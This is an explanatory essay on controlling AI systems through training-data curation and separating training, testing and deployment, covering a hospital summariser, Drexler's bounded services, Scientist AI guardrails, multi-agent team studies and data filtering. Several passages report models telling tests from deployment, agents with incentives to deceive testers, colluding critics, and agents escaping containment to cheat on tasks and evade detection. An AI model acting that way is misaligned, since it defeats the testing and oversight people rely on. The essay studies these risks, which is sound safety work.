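# Controlling AI systems through their training data and by separating training, testing and deployment

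## What training data, training, testing and deployment mean

Most AI systems in use today use machine learning. Developers run a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until they reproduce the patterns in examples, instead of writing out rules themselves. The examples are the training data, the numbers are the weights, and the weights together with the code that runs them make up the model. Because developers didn't write the rules, they can't simply read them afterwards, and have to control what the system does in other ways. One is data curation, which means choosing, removing, adding or ordering the data a model learns from. Another is stage separation, which means keeping training, testing and deployment (putting the system to use) apart, so that what happens in one affects another only through a deliberate step.

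### A hospital summariser, from raw data to release

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary from the notes of the stay, covering the course of the illness, the final diagnosis and the follow-up care. The work is slow and prone to error, and *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested five language models on it. According to *DistillNote* (2025), vendors of electronic health records have begun to deploy language-model summaries of clinical notes, and doctors use thousands of them in patient care. Suppose a company wants to build such a system.

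The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, divides the development of general-purpose AI into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. The stages overlap in practice, and different firms sometimes carry out different ones. The hospital company would almost certainly buy or download a pretrained model, because building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

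That other developer starts by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. These choices set rough limits on everything later. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international technical report, gives the rule of thumb that a model cannot learn what is not in the data and will probably learn what is there, though not always perfectly. The first half of this rule is less strict for language models, which can sometimes combine related facts into one that no document states.

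Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

L(w) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; w),

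where w stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and the sum runs over the training text. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the end the developer has a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular inclination to summarise one. From this point on, deleting a document from the dataset changes nothing in the model. Its influence is already in the weights, and only further training can alter them.

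Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour. Developers may fine-tune it on examples of good answers, here pairs of hospital notes and well-made summaries, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer and penalises those they reject. The hospital company might do some fine-tuning of its own. General-purpose models have typically not trained on data that represents the patients a medical product will serve, and IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, suggests fine-tuning as one remedy. (Whether a summariser legally counts as a medical device depends on the country and the product, but the guidance fits the case well.)

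To turn the model into a system, the company writes standing instructions, connects the model to the hospital's records, adds a filter on its outputs and builds a screen where a doctor can edit the draft. It may also supply tools, which are functions the system can call, such as a search of laboratory results or a command that files the finished summary.

The company then tests the whole system on notes that were not used in training, and must choose what to measure. Common automatic scores compare a summary's wording or meaning with a reference text, but do not measure clinical quality. *DistillNote* instead generated more than 192,000 summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and compared how well a diagnostic prediction works from the summaries and from the full notes. The summaries preserved 93 to 99 percent of the original performance, measured by how reliably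 a predictor ranks patients with a condition above patients without it. This is good evidence about the average summary, but a particular summary could still omit a detail such as a penicillin allergy.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but much around them keeps changing.

| Stage | Training data | Weights | Context and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Developers choose, remove and add | None yet | None yet |
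| Pretraining | Very large body of text | All open to change | Training text only |
| Post-training | Smaller sets of examples and ratings | Change again | Practice notes, sometimes practice tools |
| System integration | No change | No change | Company sets instructions, connects records and tools |
| Testing | No change | No change | Test notes, real or simulated tools |
| Use | New records pile up, unused | No change in a fixed version | New notes for every patient; suppliers may alter tools |
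| Update | May include the new records | May change | May change |

### Weights and context

The summariser's output depends on the model's weights, w, which are the same for everybody, and on the context, c, which is all the input the model has on that occasion. The context consists of the standing instructions, the patient's notes, any documents the system retrieves and any notes it saved earlier. The model gives each possible output y a probability p(y | w, c), and the system usually draws one output from that distribution, so two runs on the same chart can differ in wording. Training changes the weights, while ordinary use changes only the context.

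The difference matters for control because material in the weights is available to every user and hard to remove, while material in the context lasts only as long as the context. Keeping a subject out of the training data also does not stop a user from pasting a textbook on it into the context.

Context also has a size limit. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* reports that models of the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generation could process an entire set of notes at once, but *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) reports that the notes from lengthy admissions exceed even Gemini 2.0's two-million-token window. When the notes do not fit, some rule has to determine which ones to leave out, and changing that rule can change the summary as much as retraining would, even though the weights stay the same. If a system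 keeps its own saved notes from one patient to the next, its behaviour also changes with experience while its weights remain fixed.

### Predictability and controllability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. They can do this without knowing in advance exactly what a system will output, which for a summariser is hardly possible and which nobody needs. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5 percent. One system's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula with a single input can forecast where each will do badly. For two of the others, the pattern is much more complicated, if there is one.

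The same holds in the hospital. Two summarisers might each leave out something important in four summaries out of a hundred. If one does so almost only after stays of more than a month, the hospital can send those cases to a clinician and worry less about the rest. If the other's omissions follow no pattern, the hospital can't tell which summaries to check, even though the error rate is the same. For a developer, then, a system is predictable to the extent that its behaviour in use can be forecast from the training data and the tests.

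ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent, called the controller, intervene in the system's functioning. The system must show the controller its state, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. In the hospital, that might mean a log of which notes went into each draft and a switch that stops the drafting. These conditions describe a running system, but developers also need to repair a fault in every copy or take a version off the market. A wider definition is therefore more useful, in which controllability is how far developers can limit or correct what a system does, or withdraw the system.

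A system can be controllable without being predictable, or the reverse. A summariser that omits details in no pattern is not very predictable, but it is controllable if it runs on the company's own servers, a doctor approves each draft, and an engineer can shut it down within a minute. Another summariser might always drop changes of medication when the notes are too long for its context, as its tests showed. That fault is predictable, but if the developer has published the weights and several hundred hospitals have downloaded them, the developer cannot repair it in their copies. Each hospital can still switch off its own copy, so whether a system is controllable depends on who is supposed to control it.

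The two properties are not wholly independent, though. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predictability as a precondition of effective human control, and warns that a human in the loop may create a false sense of security. The doctor whose summariser makes errors with no pattern can reject any draft but doesn't know which ones to suspect. IMDRF lists the likely results among its risks: automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine over one's own knowledge, and verification fatigue. ISO/IEC notes that controllability can be important where a technique does not allow full explanation or verifiable behaviour. Both points seem right, because an off switch is most useful when a system is hard to predict, which is also when people are least likely to know that they should use it.

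### Four kinds of separation

The phrase "stage separation" covers four different arrangements, and a developer can have some of them while lacking others.

A model with fixed weights does not learn while it works, so whatever the summariser's developers learn from its use waits for a later training run. The researcher Eric Drexler makes this separation central to his case for building AI as a set of bounded services. A system that updates itself in real time could help where the training data were incomplete, but the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls such a system particularly vexing for testers because it keeps changing. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that continuous reinforcement can overweight common cases and steer a model away from rare but critical ones, gradually moving its behaviour away from what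 the testers examined. A summariser that learned every night from doctors' edits might learn to be brief from a hundred routine admissions and stop mentioning unusual drug reactions. Its own summaries would also enter the records it learns from, creating a feedback loop of the sort that IMDRF asks manufacturers of adaptive models to reduce as far as possible.

Test data has to stay separate from training data, or the score measures what the model has memorised. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) says developers should consider every source of dependence between the two sets, including patients, sites and the way staff acquired the data. If one patient's March admission is in the training set and the June admission is in the test set, much of the text may be the same. If all the notes come from one hospital, the test cannot show how well the summariser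 handles another hospital's abbreviations. Public benchmarks have a version of this problem called data contamination, where test questions appear in the training data and inflate the results. Developers also typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, and a test that guides enough of those rounds effectively becomes part of the training. The final score avoids this problem only if it comes from a set of notes that nobody consulted during those rounds.

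Developers also need a barrier between their training and test environments and the real world. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the danger of a system exploring at random while it is connected to a live hazardous process. The hospital equivalent is a summariser that can write to real charts during reinforcement learning. Developers usually prevent this with a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the system can affect, and put a copy of the records inside it. Unlike the other arrangements, this separation has an inherent drawback, because the more thoroughly developers seal off a test, the less it may resemble real use. Inputs in the live hospital can differ from those in the test, which is called distribution shift, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from deployment. Silent testing partly addresses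 the problem by running the system on the live workflow without showing clinicians its output, so the inputs are real but the drafts don't affect anyone's care. However, it can't show how doctors behave when they can see the drafts.

Each new version of a model should be approved before it replaces the last. Retraining produces a new model, which developers must evaluate and deploy afresh, according to the National Academies chapter. IMDRF asks for version control and a way to roll back to an earlier version when something goes wrong. If the hospital company's product calls a general-purpose model on another firm's servers, that firm can change the model, and the summaries may get worse even though the hospital company has changed nothing. IMDRF lists this as a deployment risk and advises manufacturers to examine a supplier's version history, update schedule and support commitments before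 building on its model.

### Who holds the weights

How much of this a developer can enforce after release depends on who has the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access: outsiders cannot use some models, can use others through chat applications or programming interfaces, and can download the weights of others, with or without the training data and code. For control, the important distinction is between models that their developer serves and open-weight models.

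Every request to a served model goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, send a correction to all users at once and shut the service down. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a served model, but on the developer's terms. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, study it and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made or ensure that their owners install an update.

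An open-weight summariser gives the hospital more control than a served one. It can run on the hospital's own machines, so patient notes need not leave the building, and the model will not change until the hospital changes it. With a served model, the developer controls which version is in use, and the hospital has to trust the developer. However, open weights also give everyone else who downloads them control over their own copy, whatever their purposes.

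The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, which is the reason for much of the official interest in data curation. Bengio and colleagues list data curation first among methods for developing safer models, and say it can be used to produce open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities. They caution that filters make mistakes and that very large datasets are hard to filter. The International AI Safety Report (2025), in an update published the previous November, described developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

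## Choosing between bounded services and an autonomous agent

A company has to decide what sort of system to build before it curates data or plans tests, and that choice affects how much the later measures can do. The hospital summariser is a bounded service, which does a specified task with limited resources and time and then stops. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human approval. For instance, a hospital could tell an agent to get patients home sooner and let it decide whether to write summaries, contact pharmacies or rearrange beds.

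In two reports for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued against the common assumptions that the most capable AI systems would be agents and that these agents would improve by rewriting themselves.

### Drexler's two reports

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) starts from a deliberately hard case in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, firms will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. Drexler proposes controlling what such systems know, which developers can do without understanding how the systems represent that knowledge.

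The first step is distillation. A system that improves other systems needs some measure of improvement, and the measure can be smallness instead of intelligence. Drexler writes the operation roughly as

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI.

The system builds the most compact version of itself that can still pass a set of learning tests. This version would leave out vocabulary, which takes a lot of information to store and is easy to teach later. It would also leave out most of history and biology, and any detailed plan for acting in the outside world, because a plan takes information to store and the tests don't require it. The result is something like an infant, with a great capacity to learn and very little knowledge.

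Developers then teach each copy a separate subject and record what it is taught, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A copy that designs aircraft structures never needs to see anything about politics. Each copy restarts from the same saved state for every task, so it can't build up a picture of the world from its tasks, and a second round of distillation can remove its ability to learn. Finally, developers connect the specialized copies. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one component discusses requirements with the customer, another turns them into a formal specification, others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator files the successful ones in a catalogue. The system as a whole can therefore learn from experience, but only by storing designs.

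*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies the same thinking to AI as a whole. It describes "comprehensive AI services", in which some services do tasks for people and others develop new services. Together they can eventually do anything, although no single service can. This depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and an expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards shape a system during training, but the trained system works without them.

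The 2019 report lists six external constraints on a system. Five come from the earlier report: metered knowledge, distillation, restarts from a saved state, focused curricula and the composition of specialists. The sixth is optimisation. Drexler points out that strong optimisation, though often feared in AI, can limit a system's abilities. When developers penalise a system for the memory and computing time it uses, they remove abilities that its task doesn't need, much as the designers of a racing car leave no room for passengers. This only works if the task is bounded and the penalties are really part of the objective.

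### Four claims and three concessions

Drexler's case can be reduced to four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others:

1. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, is absent from its outputs, apart from what the system can infer.
2. A released version can be a fixed, stable object.
3. Keeping products apart from the process that develops them makes tests informative.
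4. Developers can combine bounded services into general capability, so self-modifying agents are optional.

The claim about absent information has a mathematical core. Let Z be some unknown fact, D the training data, c the context and y the output. If the training program and its random numbers carry no information about Z, then y can depend on Z only through D and c, and a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

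I(Z; y) ≤ I(Z; D, c),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the data and the context reveal nothing about Z, the output can't either, except by luck. The trouble is that the right-hand side includes everything the data reveal indirectly. Drexler gives an easy case: nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. A laboratory procedure is harder, because the data may contain all the chemistry from which an expert would work it out. Drexler conceded in 2015 that, for informal knowledge of the world, the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", and only experiments with filtered data can show how far it goes in practice.

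The weights of a given version can, almost by definition, be held fixed, but saved notes or altered tools can still change its behaviour.

The claim about tests is more substantial. In the older picture, a self-improving agent keeps changing itself while in use, so the system tested today may be different tomorrow. Drexler adds that a component would be easier to assess on its own than inside an agent with goals, where it might have an incentive to deceive its testers. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, which weakens this advantage even when the product never changes.

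Besides the difficulty of bounding inference, Drexler concedes that no bright line divides safe services from unsafe agents. He had already noted in 2015 that developers can build a risky system from safe components. He also expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and thinks that good AI-development services would make such agents easier to build.

A bounded task may need very broad knowledge. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns one string of text into another. Drexler welcomes this because it means a system can be safe without being ignorant. However, it also means that the limits on such a system come from its training and interface, and that anyone who can get the model to do something else can still use its knowledge.

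### Planning and booking a trip

Suppose a traveller wants four days in Lisbon in June for under £900. A company could build either design to arrange it.

| Step | Bounded services | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Developers choose examples for each service | Developers choose the starting data; the agent's practice runs generate more |
| Interpreting the request | One service fills in dates, places and a budget, and the traveller confirms them | The agent interprets the request and may reinterpret it later |
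| Gathering information | Each service queries a fixed list of sources | The agent decides where to look and what to read |
| Choosing an itinerary | A planner ranks options and the traveller picks one | The agent picks one |
| Paying | The traveller approves a sum and a payment service charges exactly that | The agent pays, up to the limit on its account |
| Dealing with a cancelled flight | The traveller makes a new request | The agent rebooks, perhaps while the traveller is asleep |
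| Testing beforehand | Developers test each service, then the whole chain | Developers test a sample of whole trips on simulated sites |

The agent is clearly more useful when the flight is cancelled, but its developers have less control over the data it sees, because it may read on a website what they filtered out of its training. It is also harder to test. With 20 possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences. A million simulated trips would cover almost none of them, and the developers would have to hope that the rest resemble the ones they tried. The payment service takes only a few inputs, so a tester can check fairly thoroughly that it refuses any sum the traveller hasn't approved.

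Testing each service separately doesn't test how they work together, though. Suppose the flight lands at 00:40 on 13 June. The flight service correctly reports an arrival on 13 June, the hotel service correctly books a room for the night of 13 June, and the traveller has nowhere to sleep until the afternoon. Both services would pass their own tests, so developers who use separate services have to arrange explicitly for the whole trip to be checked.

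### Tools, agents and who chooses the data

The idea of leaving the final action to a person predates Drexler's reports. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software, so an extremely capable system could run as a tool and have no reason to trick anybody.

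The essayist Gwern quotes this proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that it won't last, partly for economic reasons. Customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. People are also slow. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process, and the better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human. Legal rules and fear of accidents may delay this, but Gwern expects the pressure to remove the human to persist.

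The less obvious reason is that a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer, because some examples are much more informative than others. To find a cut-off point on a line from 0 to 1 to within a distance ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε randomly placed examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval. For a precision of one in a thousand, that is about ten questions instead of about a thousand examples. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level, from a network that chooses which part of an image to examine to one that chooses what to do in the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Human records also leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system trained only on them may fail badly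 outside routine use.

He also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is about performance and doesn't show whether anyone can predict or correct the agent.

The economic argument seems right. The argument about learning is less damaging to Drexler than to Karnofsky, because a program can choose its own data during development and then stop learning. Developers could freeze AlphaGo after its self-play and release a version that plays Go without learning more. Drexler himself says that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks. But the argument is a problem for data curation, because when a learner generates or selects its own examples, the developers no longer know in advance what it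 will learn from.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't ask for a human in every loop. But he thinks that training a model to predict static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He estimates that 99.9 percent of GPT-3.5's computation went into its next-token predictor, with a light "adapter" on top to make it a useful chatbot. If that pattern holds, most of a model's ability comes from data that developers can inspect before training begins.

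Barak's figure is for a model from 2022, so it can't settle how later agents get their abilities. It is also worrying, because if a light adapter is enough to turn a predictor into a chatbot, a fairly light one may be enough to turn it into an agent. A company that has built the predictor would then have done most of the work needed to build either. Gwern thought the risk of a tool containing dangerous planning of its own was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

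### Whether services can compete when combined

The most direct criticism of Drexler's fourth claim came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the 2019 report with Drexler before it was published. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agrees that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

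The second half of the dilemma depends on whether tasks can be divided among separate services. Ngo gives his own essay as an example. To write it, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He can't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass such an impression to a service that wrote essays. He accepts that an advanced system may have modules, but if people have to specify, or even understand, what passes between them, he expects the system to be less competitive than one that learned its own internal structure. A family's move abroad is harder to divide than a trip, because the job, visa, school and house all depend on one another, while airlines and hotels already sell the parts of a trip separately.

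A system of bounded services also needs an overseer to decide which services to use. Ngo argues that doing this for new and complex tasks would require broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans, and that a goal-directed overseer could use the other services for its own ends. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. The disagreement would then again be about whether a system divided into services can compete with a single autonomous agent, which is an empirical question.

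In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report. He thought that his abstract model fitted events quite well, but he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, a single general technology appeared that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions in its context. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He thought general agents might be more directly within reach than he had assumed, and that their development was likely. He also worried that a model able to play many human characters could readily play a dangerous agent. Still, he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than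 an organisation of task-focused ones.

This reassessment gives up some of the safety of the 2015 specialist, which was safe partly because its knowledge was limited. A service built on a general language model has broad knowledge, and fine-tuning, instructions and permissions set its boundaries. This puts it on the difficult side of Ngo's dilemma, where each service is powerful and has to be made safe individually. Knowledge metering could still help, but only if developers filter the general model's training data or find a way to confine part of what it learns.

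### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed another way to get the benefits of a very capable model without making it an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the proposal, Scientist AI, as a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It could assist human researchers or act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026.

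In that argument, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages, and each involves either data curation or stage separation. Developers first convert their sources into statements that distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". A politician's speech becomes evidence that the politician said certain things, and the model's task is to explain it rather than to imitate it. Next they train a Predictor, Q, to approximate a Bayesian posterior,

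Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x), where Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ).

Here P₀ is a prior (a starting set of probabilities), and Dₙ is the fixed set of converted statements. The Predictor gives the probability that statement y is true in context x. Training must be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, so nothing that happens after a prediction is released may influence the weights or the choice of the next Predictor. This strict form of stage separation rules out the ordinary practice of rewarding a model for answers that people like.

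In deployment, the last stage, separate code that people can audit handles actions such as searching or using tools, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The Predictor checks each action beforehand, and the code withholds any action that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α compared with doing nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious failure at 1 in 1,000 without the patch and 1 in 100 with it. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with α set to 2 would block the installation.

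Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Serious harm would get past the guardrail only if a Predictor underestimated it in a coordinated way across many queries. Few of the Predictors that training could start from do this, and no training signal favours those that do.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper states what the conversion of sources must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the data adversarially. The result covers hidden goals within the Predictor, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe just because it contains a Predictor.

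TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio as saying that the guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, and that somebody would have to pay to train it at the same scale as the leading models. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), and a PR Newswire release announces a joint commitment from Canada and Germany of up to $300 million. Even with this funding, LawZero still has to show that a Predictor trained this way can keep up with the agents it is supposed to check.

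### What companies have built

Companies have meanwhile gone ahead with agents, largely as Gwern predicted. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported that agents were taking on more work in shared codebases and markets. It predicts that some institutions will consist entirely of agents, where agents are faster or cheaper.

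However, some agents are arranged in ways that resemble what Drexler described. The law student Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes products in which a primary agent divides a request into subtasks and delegates them to specialised agents, often from different companies. Google has compared this to a team of specialists, and both Google and OpenAI supply software for connecting the agents. A general assistant asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon might pass the flights to one firm's agent and the hotel to another's.

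The fourth claim therefore looks half right. Developers have reached very broad capability without relying on an agent that rewrites itself, since they still train models and release them in versions. But the parts they combine are often agents themselves, with wide knowledge and considerable freedom to act. Drexler always allowed for agents among the services, provided that their tasks were bounded, but this condition has held less and less. An agent doesn't have to modify itself to do what Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). In incidents from the preceding months, agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them.

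### Whether members of a team check one another

Drexler argues for combining systems partly on safety grounds. If one system proposes an answer and several others criticise it, a bad answer has to get past all of them. This safeguard could fail if the systems colluded, but Drexler argues that collusion is fragile when they are numerous, differ in their knowledge and roles, keep no memory between tasks, and any one of them can upset the scheme by defecting. He thinks developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because diverse proposers and critics give better answers.

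*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents which behave well alone can behave worse as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In its main experiment, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A single agent did the same job for comparison. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, because catching 95 percent of cases meant treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which alone averaged $1,080 per patient across the whole group.

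The teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

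The main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had a module to write and tended to stay within it. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled statistically for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. Another model judged these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for its judgements, but it was also given the outcome of each run, which might have biased them. The same behaviours explained much less of the difference on the recommender.

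Critics of the kind Drexler recommends did not consistently close the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most effective arrangement had the manager write a safety specification at the start and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents for every model. On the recommender, it did so for most models but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. A similar remedy, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, worked for teams writing consulting proposals.

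The study is not a full test of Drexler's design. Each team's agents ran on the same model and shared a goal, whereas he wanted critics with different knowledge and opposed objectives, who might have done better. All the models also came from one developer. But the study does show that an absence of collusion is not enough, because agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone can still leave a fault for someone else to find. In the travel example, the flight and hotel agents could review each other's work without either checking where the traveller will sleep.

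The successful remedy is also relevant to Ngo's worry about the overseer, because it restored safety by letting one agent, the safety lead, see the whole system and change any part of it. In these experiments, the safety lead had a single program to look after and a definite point at which to stop. On an open-ended project, it would need broader knowledge, longer plans and more authority, and developers would then have to find a way to check it.

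## Choosing what to leave out and filtering it from the training data

Most bounded services and agents now run on general language models, which get most of their knowledge from pretraining data. A developer who wants either kind of system to lack some dangerous knowledge therefore has to start with that data. Data filtering applies Drexler's claim that information absent from a system's inputs will be absent from its outputs unless the system can infer it. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how well filtering works.

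### From a feared capability to a filtered dataset

The developer first chooses a capability to prevent, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then divides the relevant knowledge into a target domain, which the filter should remove, and a retained domain, which it should leave alone. The two are hard to separate because the same document can belong to both. For example, a paper on the mutations that let a flu virus spread through the air could help somebody plan an attack or design a vaccine.

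The developer also needs to test whether the filtering worked, but without writing questions about how to make weapons. The usual substitute is WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biological processes and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but close to the dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject would score about 25 percent by guessing.

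Next, people or language models label each document in a sample as one to remove or keep, and the developer trains a classifier on the sample. The classifier, a program smaller than the language model, scores every document in the full dataset. The developer picks a threshold, removes the documents that score above it, and trains the language model on the rest.

Finally, the developer compares the filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size that trained on the same number of tokens. If the filtered model had trained on fewer tokens, it might score lower only because of the shorter training. To keep the numbers equal, the developer can replace the removed data with data from a larger pool or train on some of the remaining data twice. Pretraining a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, so most published comparisons use much smaller models.

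### Small error rates in a very large dataset

Suppose a dataset has 400 million documents, of which 0.1 percent, or 400,000, belong to the target domain. The classifier has a recall of 95 percent, meaning that it catches 95 percent of the targets, and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless documents. It leaves 20,000 targets in the data and removes about 4 million harmless documents. The share of removed documents that really are targets, called precision, is

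precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of targets in the dataset. Here it comes to about 9 percent. The classifier sounds accurate, but harmless documents outnumber targets by a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the removals.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two rows show what a stricter and a looser setting of the same classifier might do.

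| Score needed for removal | Recall | False-positive rate | Targets left in | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 0.4 million | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 20,000 | 4 million | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 4,000 | 20 million | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 60 harmless documents for each extra target caught. Lowering it from middle to low removes about 1,000. If a missed target does k times as much damage as a lost harmless document, the developer should remove any document whose probability of being a target is above 1/(1 + k). A developer who is worried enough about the target domain will therefore remove documents that are almost certainly harmless.

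This could be worthwhile, since 4 million documents are only 1 percent of the dataset, but false positives tend to resemble the targets. If the dataset contains 8 million documents on ordinary biology, and 3 million of the false positives are among them, the filter removes more than a third of the model's training data on ordinary biology.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, a model that turns text into images, the word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in the captions, while "man" became only 6 percent less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also have been biased. It responded by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made less common.

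A model can learn from even a small amount of targeted material that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

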